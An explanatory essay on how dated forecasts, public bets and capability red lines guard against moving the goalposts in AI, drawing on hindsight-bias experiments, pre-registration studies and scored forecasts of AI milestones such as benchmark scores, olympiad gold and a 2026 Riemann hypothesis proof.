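# Recorded forecasts, public bets and capability red lines as guards against moving the goalposts in AI

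## What does it mean to move the goalposts, and why would a written record help?

Moving the goalposts means changing the test for a claim or an achievement after the result is known, so that the claim no longer counts as refuted or the achievement no longer counts. In artificial intelligence, people are usually accused of this when they called a feat far off, or a mark of real intelligence, and then found it unremarkable once a machine managed it. Some writers call this pattern the "AI effect". Forecasters, bettors and AI companies have tried to guard against it by committing to specific wording in advance, through published and dated forecasts, public bets, and promises to respond in particular ways if an AI model reaches a named capability.

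A recent case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model, Claude. Few people had expected it so soon. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that only days earlier the central estimate for a solution on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2035, and that a month before that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. In September 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had criticized an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might even attempt the problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that a dinner guest asked him on the evening before the announcement whether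 an AI proof was still several years off.

Soon afterwards some commentators were calling the proof a lesser thing. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, proposed a new definition of proof, as something shareable and intelligible that gives human beings insight, and held that the AI proofs do not meet it. Others reasoned that a problem solved sooner than expected must have been easier than expected. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that it was especially useful or technically innovative, and pointed to its 250,000 pages as hardly elegant. (Alpöge later said that the page count was a joke and, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the true figure is about 60,000.)

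It is not clear that anyone moved the goalposts in this case. The people who gave late dates and the people who called the triumph empty are mostly different people, and a community can seem to have changed its mind when different members spoke up at different times. Marcus comes closest to having done both, but the 2024 rebuke contained no date or probability, and the 2026 verdict was mixed. A demand that proofs be intelligible may also be reasonable. Its timing invites suspicion, though, and without an earlier statement of the demand, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the standard is new.

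An achievement can also come to seem less impressive without anyone changing the test. Because of hindsight bias, people who know an outcome tend to see it as more foreseeable than it was and to misremember what they expected. Someone who comes to feel that an AI proof was always going to arrive around 2026 can play down its significance without redefining "proof".

In *When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan*, Sakakibara and Ozono (2026) measured hindsight bias and goalpost-moving separately in the same people. A rumour that began with a manga artist's dream held that a great disaster would strike Japan on 5 July 2025. Two days before the date, and again five days after it had passed quietly, 318 adults rated how far they believed, or had believed, the prophecy. They also said how many deaths, in what place and how close to the date, would count as its fulfilment. Belief averaged 2.18 on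 a seven-point scale before the date, but people later recalled it as 1.89. Their criteria barely changed, except that those who had believed more strongly loosened the time window. Even their belief was generally weak, as only five people in the sample had scored five or above. Sakakibara and Ozono suggest that the date was the one part of the prophecy everybody knew, so it was the only part whose failure needed explaining away. If they are right, people who vaguely claim that machines lack "real understanding" may never need to move the goalposts, because they never specified what would prove them wrong.

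### The founding experiments

The experimental work on hindsight bias began in 1975 with a paper that Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprints. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to divide 100% among four possible outcomes. One group saw only the passage. Each of four other groups saw the same passage with one more sentence, which presented one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. For three of those groups the sentence was false. The English-speaking students who read about the Gurkha war gave these average probabilities:

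| Outcome | Readers who did not know the result | Readers who believed this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four different events, which gave 24 comparisons. In every one, readers gave a higher probability to the outcome they were told had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The news multiplied an outcome's odds more when that outcome had seemed less likely. Readers also weighed the evidence differently depending on which outcome they believed. Those who believed that the British had won found it highly relevant that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won thought this mattered much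 less.

Raising an estimate after the event can be reasonable, because the outcome is evidence about the forces that produced it. In his second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 new students, who had each read a supposed outcome, to answer as they would have without knowing it. This should have removed the effect of legitimate learning, but their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who really did not know. Another 94 students, who guessed how other, uninformed students had answered, overshot by 8.7 points.

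Those experiments compared different groups of people, whereas *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published as a journal article in 1975) compared the same people at different times. In 1972, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, students in Israel put probabilities on fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Later, without warning, the researchers asked them to reproduce their probabilities and then to say which of the events had occurred.

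About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had for events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers for these events, an original estimate of 20% corresponds to a remembered estimate of about 61%. The distortion was much weaker for events the students believed had not happened, with 57% tending to remember giving lower probabilities than they had.

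The students therefore remembered few surprises. They believed that one in ten of the events they had rated impossible had occurred, but they remembered giving a probability below 30% to hardly any of the events they thought had occurred. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that people who remember so few surprises would see no reason to forecast differently. Students who had made no forecast beforehand and merely reconstructed what they would have said showed much the same bias, so there was little sign that stating a forecast protects the memory of it. The researchers could detect the misremembered forecasts only because they had kept the questionnaires.

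Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found a mean bias of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. Roughly, a person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a person who doesn't about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias. In an earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) reported a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. On the usual conversion, that is about 0.35 standard deviations, close to the later estimate. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events, the category that includes AI milestones.

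Attempts to replicate the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's catalogue entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The meta-analyses make it unlikely that the bias is an artefact of one laboratory, but they don't support the idea that everyone completely rewrites their memory of the past.

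### What a record can correct

*Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), divides the bias into three components. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that, under the circumstances, things could not have gone otherwise. Foreseeability is the belief that one knew, or could have known, what was coming. Experiments can separate the components to some degree, although Roese and Vohs describe the evidence for this as sparse.

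They also arise in different ways. People misremember their old judgements partly because they fail to retrieve them, but more because new information reorganises what they already knew. An outcome seems more inevitable the better people can explain it, and a surprising one seems inevitable only once they have found a cause that explains the surprise. "The problem was easier than expected" looks like such an explanation. The feeling of having foreseen an event depends more on how easily people can make sense of it and on their wish to think well of themselves. Bystanders to a defeat tend to say they just knew it would happen, while people who were in charge of a failure are more inclined to say nobody could have seen it coming.

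A written record directly corrects only memory distortion. Anyone who wrote "10% by 2030" can reread it. Recording the date of the forecast also helps, because people misremember timing too. In an experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese that the review describes, people watched a sequence of events unfold and repeatedly estimated how it would end. They later recalled quite accurately how their confidence had grown, but placed each gain earlier than it had occurred.

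Someone can read their old forecast, admit the error, and still feel that the result was bound to happen. Evidence on this comes from pre-registration, the scientific practice of publishing a study's hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data. In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) surveyed 351 people presenting posters at conferences and found no relation between whether presenters had pre-registered and how expected their results seemed to them afterwards. The correlation was −0.01, as quoted in Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. Many reformers had assumed that pre-registration would protect researchers from hindsight bias, and Blank and colleagues call their study the first empirical test of that assumption. It was a survey, not an experiment, and scientists who pre-register may differ from those who do not.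 Blank and colleagues also suspect that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is, in which case there may have been little bias for pre-registration to remove.

The best-supported way to reduce people's sense that an outcome was inevitable or foreseeable is to make them explain how things could have gone differently. Roese and Vohs call this strategy "consider the opposite" and judge it consistently effective. In a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues, physicians who had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been correct showed less hindsight bias than physicians who weren't asked to, though they still showed some. The technique can backfire when people have to produce too many alternative explanations. Ten are hard to think of, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were never plausible, so Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two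 or three.

Other research gives some reason to doubt their optimism. Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller, on average, in studies that tried to reduce it, although that average could hide one technique that works among several that don't. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect and that helping them reconstruct their past perspective "might help". A written record could plausibly help with that reconstruction if it included reasons as well as a number. A forecaster who wrote down in 2024 why an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis looked remote could reread those reasons and recover at least part of that earlier perspective. None of these studies tested this directly.

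### Forecasts, bets and red lines

A recorded forecast is a dated, public prediction made before anyone knows the outcome, preferably with a probability and a deadline. One example is the Metaculus page on the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the site's projection was still in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many users don't update their old forecasts, so real opinion in November probably favored a date somewhat earlier than 2035, "but not anything like 2026". Even an outdated record is enough to rebut the claim that everybody saw the proof coming.

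Public bets add a stake and an opponent. The two sides agree on resolution criteria, the written rules that decide who has won, and each has a reason to object if the other later interprets those rules in their own favor. Prediction markets extend this to many bettors, and the price serves as a running forecast. After the Riemann proof, the odds on a real-money market that P versus NP (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve) would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks the jump was an overreaction but that the old price was too low. Whether or not he is right, the market's dated prices record how much the news changed the forecasts of people with money at risk.

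A capability red line names an AI capability before any model has it and states the response that is supposed to follow when one does. It is usually written as an if-then commitment, "if a model can do X, we will do Y", where Y may be a safeguard, a delay or a halt. AI companies publish theirs in documents called safety frameworks. Red lines are a form of precommitment, in which people restrict their own later choices because they expect to be tempted to choose differently. A company with a finished and valuable model has obvious reasons to decide that the capability is less dangerous than it once feared.

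Forecasts and bets therefore serve a different purpose from red lines. They record what people expected, and they succeed if the record survives and is clear enough to judge. A lost bet obliges the loser to pay, but it does not oblige anyone to handle an AI system differently. A red line succeeds only if it constrains what the company does. If it fails, it can still serve as a record, because outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it did.

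A warning sign can be on record without obliging anyone to act, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the hypothesis the challenge that people most often named in advance as a warning sign. In 2024 the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that he would not want to meet an AI able to prove it, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". His remark was public and specific, and he made it two years before the proof, but it did not say what anyone should do if an AI succeeded.

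## Why should a prediction made in advance count for more than an explanation given afterwards?

Recorded forecasts, public bets and red lines all rest on the assumption that what people commit to before an event deserves more weight than what they say after it. Philosophers of science have long argued about a version of this, contrasting prediction with accommodation, in which someone builds or adjusts a theory to fit known facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) follows the dispute from the 1840s, when William Whewell held that luck could not explain a theory's success in foretelling something surprising, so the theory must be true. John Stuart Mill thought such successes "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientific thinkers should care much about them.

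In 1921, John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people confuse the date of a hypothesis with the reasons behind it. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, and that reason together with the data makes a stronger case than the data alone. If the hypothesis was only a guess, having made it early doesn't strengthen the case.

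Ronald Giere argued that facts used to build a theory cannot support it at all, because they never had a chance of refuting it. Deborah Mayo gave a counterexample in which someone averages the test scores of everyone in a class and then hypothesizes that the class average is that number. The hypothesis comes entirely from the scores, yet they support it about as well as data can support anything, since a wrong average would not have fitted them.

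A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why the timing still seems to matter. One person watches 99 coin tosses with no apparent pattern, then writes down a theory consisting of those results plus a prediction of heads on the next toss. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory, supported by the same evidence, but most of us would trust only the second person about the hundredth toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so that person almost certainly has some reliable method.

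Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. It then hardly matters who wrote the list first, because anyone can see the pattern and judge it directly. In Maher's version, nobody can see why the list should be right, and the only sign that there is a reason is that it was written in advance. Philosophers use the term weak predictivism for the view that prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory credible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even some declared opponents of predictivism accept this view or nearly accept it. Philosophers still disagree about whether prediction has any value beyond that.

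Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that what an early date can reveal is the absence of overfitting. Real data contain errors and accidents, so even a good theory will not fit them perfectly. A theory that fits too well has usually absorbed the accidents, and it will do badly on new cases. Statisticians have ways to correct for this. One that Hitchcock and Sober draw on, due to Hirotugu Akaike, estimates how well a model will predict new data:

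score = log(probability of the data under the model's best-fitting version) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters in the model. Each extra parameter adds a one-point penalty, which it offsets only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and successfully predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers after seeing everything. If we know both theories and can calculate their scores, or if the two theories are identical, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data. If we don't know the theories, or don't know how Penny and Annie arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on which situation is more common in science.

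Timing matters for most AI forecasts because few forecasters publish a theory explicit enough for anyone to count its parameters. For example, a skeptic might hold that machines succeed only at tasks that need no real understanding. After each success, the skeptic can add that chess, Go or proving theorems turned out not to need understanding. The theory then fits the whole record, but each addition works like another adjustable parameter and doesn't help predict whether machines will succeed at the next task. An enthusiast who explains each missed date by a new, unforeseeable obstacle is doing the same thing.

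Making predictions in advance also has a drawback. Finnur Dellsén has argued that data are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated when a theory is built to explain them afterwards, presumably because a scientist who has already announced a prediction has a motive to make it come true. Forecasters have a similar motive to interpret events in their own favor. Recording a prediction early protects against adjusting the theory to fit the facts, but it may make people more likely to misrepresent the facts.

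### What a stated probability puts at risk

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows how much a forecast can gain or lose. Suppose that a sceptical view gives a 5% probability to AI proving some famous conjecture before a deadline, and a bullish view gives it 50%. An observer who takes only these two views seriously can compare them using odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the event on the bullish view ÷ probability of the event on the sceptical view)

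If the proof arrives, the fraction is 50 ÷ 5, so the odds in favor of the bullish view rise tenfold. If the deadline passes without a proof, the fraction is 50 ÷ 95 and the sceptical view gains, though only by a factor of 1.9. For an observer who began by favoring the sceptical view four to one, the results are:

| | Sceptical view | Bullish view |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's confidence at the start | 80% | 20% |
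| Confidence if the proof arrives in time | 29% | 71% |
| Confidence if it does not | 88% | 12% |

If someone holds that machines do not really understand mathematics but never said how likely a proof was, there is no number to put into the formula, so neither outcome can move the odds for or against that view. An observer could estimate the probability the view implied, but then the argument would be about the observer's estimate. Gary Marcus's rebuke of 2024 has the same problem because it gave no date or probability. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to count against it, but no one can calculate by how much.

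People who wait until afterwards to state a probability can also claim probabilities that add up to more than 100%. A view that gives the event a 50% chance of happening must also give it a 50% chance of not happening. Someone who would claim to have thought it 50% likely if it happened, and 95% unlikely if it didn't, has assigned a total of 145%. Karl Popper made a similar complaint about Marx's theory of history and Freudian psychoanalysis. Their supporters could adjust the explanations to fit whatever occurred, so the theories were never at risk of being refuted.

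The formula contains no dates, which supports Keynes. If the sceptical view implied 5%, the proof counts against it by the same amount whether somebody wrote the number down in 2024 or worked it out last week. But the number is hard to work out once the outcome is known. A person who knows that an event has happened gives it a probability of 100%, so on a literal reading of Bayes' theorem the event can no longer support any hypothesis. Colin Howson's solution is to use the probabilities the person would have had without knowing the outcome. Fischhoff asked students to do almost exactly that, and their answers were 9.2 percentage points too high on average. If hindsight raised a sceptic's 5% by that much, the factor of ten would shrink to about three and a half.

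### How pre-registration has fared

Scientists can fool themselves in the same way with their own results. Mayo discusses a study that compared many aspects of infant training, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, some correlations were likely to appear by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, a researcher who makes twenty independent comparisons between unrelated things has a 64% chance of getting at least one "significant" result. Pre-registration is supposed to stop researchers from presenting that result as the one they were looking for.

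Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main result a trial sets out to measure. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had entered all of the later trials in a public registry before publishing, but none of the earlier ones. In 12 of the later trials, researchers reported a significant improvement in some other heart-related measure, so they might have been able to report almost half of the later trials as successes if they hadn't declared a primary outcome.

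Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. They found no sign that the later trials faced tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials. A change in the kind of outcome measured does not seem to explain the fall. About half of the earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which may be easier to improve than survival. But among the trials in their list whose primary outcome was death or an event such as a stroke, 7 of the 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

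In psychology, the strongest evidence concerns registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported each paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Parapsychologists tried an early version of the format long before mainstream psychologists used it, and Wiseman and Watt (2026) note in *Study preregistration* that those reports also contained fewer significant results than traditional articles.

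The gap in psychology is too large to attribute to the fixed plan alone. Journals that agree in advance to publish a study cannot reject it for finding no effect, so they print null results that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt.

Ordinary pre-registration, where researchers post a plan and then submit the finished paper as usual, has a much weaker record. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, averaging about 960 participants against 537, but were no less likely to report significant results. In sports science, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, found full support for the hypothesis in 45% of pre-registered papers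 and 57% of the others, a difference they call negligible. When they checked the original plans, they found that 93 of the 134 pre-registered papers that stated a hypothesis had registered either a different one or none.

### Who checks the plan

The same problem occurs in leading medical journals. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five such journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes specified before each trial began with those reported in the paper, and accepted any change that the paper disclosed, as the journals' reporting standard allows. Even so, the papers correctly reported only 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that these were new.

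Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they were sent. Editors at the *New England Journal* said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the plan, but this took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", since the original plan may turn out to be poor. That is true, but researchers can meet the standard by disclosing and explaining any change. Goldacre's team added two outcomes to their own study after writing its protocol, and said so in the paper.

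These five journals were not unusual. A meta-analysis, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), drew on checks of 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, although the estimate includes some changes that the researchers disclosed. In one of its examples, researchers registered sharpness of vision after six months but published the rate of short-sightedness over three years. A reader who had not looked up the registration would have had no reason to suspect a switch.

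Peer reviewers could catch such switches, but few seem to try. *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations* reports on the published review histories of 201 pre-registered articles in the PLOS journals. An editor or reviewer had opened the plan in 14% of cases, and in 10% someone had clearly commented on how it related to the paper. The true figures could be higher, since some may have read a plan without mentioning it. Giving reviewers the registration details may not be enough either. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* describes a trial in which doing so made no detectable difference.

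Registration works only if someone compares the result with the plan, which is more likely when it is a particular person's job. In registered reports, that job falls to the reviewers, who approved the plan before the results arrived. Likewise, a forecast about AI restrains people only if someone later compares it with what happened.

### Where AI forecasts differ from experiments

Forecasters can't repeat a test the way experimenters can, even when they keep careful records. A researcher who doubts the result of a drug trial can run another, but AI has only one history, and nobody can rerun the years from 2024 to 2026 to see how often a proof of the Riemann hypothesis turns up. About one in twenty events forecast at 5% should occur, so a single occurrence doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether a forecaster's 5% events happen about 5% of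 the time. Climate scientists also have a single history to work with, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about whether prediction deserves extra credit in climate science.

A long series of forecasts may also contain less evidence than it appears to, because ten misses may all come from one mistake about the speed of progress. Suppose a sceptic gave each of two milestones a 5% chance, a bull gave each 50%, and AI reached both. Together, the two successes would favour the bull's view by a factor of a hundred only if the first gave neither side reason to change its forecast for the second. In practice, the same improvement in AI models may produce both. If the first success would have led the sceptic to raise the second forecast to 40% and the bull to 80%, the second success adds only a factor of two, for a total of twenty.

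Forecasters can also choose which predictions to remind people of. Someone who publishes dozens will have a few impressive successes by luck, as the researchers who compared weaning with nail-biting did. No registry requires forecasters to list their failures too.

People can also disagree about whether the predicted outcome has happened. One of the heart trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list had death from any cause within 30 days as its primary outcome, and doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves more room for disagreement, because under De Toffoli and Duede's definition, the 17 million lines of computer-checked mathematics are not a proof. Two observers who both start out 80% confident in the sceptical view and follow Bayes' theorem perfectly could therefore move in opposite directions. The one who accepts the mathematics as a proof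 becomes 71% confident in the bullish view, while the one who doesn't will be 88% confident in the sceptical view once the deadline passes.

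## What do recorded forecasts of AI progress show about surprise?

If a forecaster wrote down a probability, anyone can later calculate how surprising the outcome was on that forecaster's view. The standard measure is:

surprise = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

The unit of surprise is the bit. A fair coin landing heads is one bit, two heads in a row are two bits, and each further halving of the probability adds one more.

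In the most-quoted example in AI, from 2022, a group of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The result should have given the superforecasters about 5.4 bits of surprise (−log₂ 0.023), a little more than five heads in a row would. Experts in the same study gave it 8.6%, or 3.5 bits.

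Forecasting researchers more often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters' score on the olympiad question was (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' was 0.84. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

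| Probability given | Surprise if it happens | Surprise if it doesn't | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 0.03 bits | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| 8.6% | 3.5 bits | 0.13 bits | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.3 bits | 2.3 bits | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The Brier score can't go above 1, so it hardly distinguishes a forecast of 2% from one of 0.002%. Surprise has no upper limit, and is infinite for a forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happened. On both measures, forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect an average Brier score of 0.16 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.20 by claiming to be certain. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.7 bits of surprise over a long run of 80% forecasts.

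Researchers now score AI models in the same way. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, compared language models with people on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models of the time appeared to beat the site's crowd on Brier score, but they did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

### Mathematics, 2021 to 2025

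One of the first careful records came from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had released MATH, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of problems from mathematics contests. In August 2021 the best AI system got 6.9% of them right. Steinhardt's group paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform that rewards people for accurate forecasts, and asked people to predict the best score in June of each of the next four years. For June 2022 the forecasters predicted 12.7%. The actual score was 50.3%, about what they had expected for 2025 (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*).

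The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. They predicted 57%, and the best system scored about 68%. They slightly underestimated progress in recognizing actions in videos. They overestimated progress on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

The 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. Until then the best score had been about 7%, so if the deadline had fallen one day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too bullish about MATH. A forecast for a single date can look very good or very bad because of a small difference in timing. But a separate forecast is evidence that the surprise was real. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The 50.3% result came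 four years before that date and was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast.

Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts too aggressive, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. At least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But the researchers had not recorded any predictions, so he could not check this suspicion. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he suggests that experts improved partly because they were now making formal predictions, whereas the expert opinions he had in mind a year earlier came from "informal hallway conversations". He also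 admits that experts who volunteer a forecast may be better forecasters than those who don't, and two forecasts are very few to judge by.

The olympiad odds come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. By 2025, the organizers could score 38 of its 172 questions. They published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the questions concerned AI benchmarks or the olympiad, and these are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

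| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |

The superforecasters' surprise adds up to 15 bits and the experts' to 9. If the four results were independent, the 6-bit gap would favor the experts' view by about 65 to one. The true factor is smaller because general improvements in language models contributed to all four results.

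The AI experts may have been more accurate about AI because experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and not because they understood AI better. The experts on climate technology expected too much progress in theirs. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also further off than the superforecasters on how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the recent trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that never happened.

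### Biology: high test scores, little help in the laboratory

Forecasters have made errors in both directions about AI and biology. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most expected it after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone whose median estimate was after 2030 had given less than a 50% chance of it happening by then, so the result should have surprised them by more than one bit, and probably by much more.

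The same experts had also estimated how such a result would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. The typical expert put that risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI could match the top team. An expert who now found the result unimportant would have to explain what was wrong with the earlier estimate.

That explanation might be right, because another study gave a different picture of how useful AI was. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomized trial. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had ordinary internet access, and the other could also use the language models of mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards. The forecasters expected 12% of the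 first group and 27% of the second to complete the three core tasks. In fact 6.6% and 5.2% did, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast that 40% of the novices with AI would succeed. Superforecasters came closest at 16%, though Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small. The virologists may have underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner, since they also expected 30% of the novices without AI to succeed.

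### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest asked people to predict what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. The 421 forecasters were mostly early in their careers and unusually bullish. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

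| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
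| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most benchmark results well, but made their largest errors on other questions. Revenue was almost double their forecast, and the public was much less worried than they expected. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given a forecast of only $19 billion, which was still too low.

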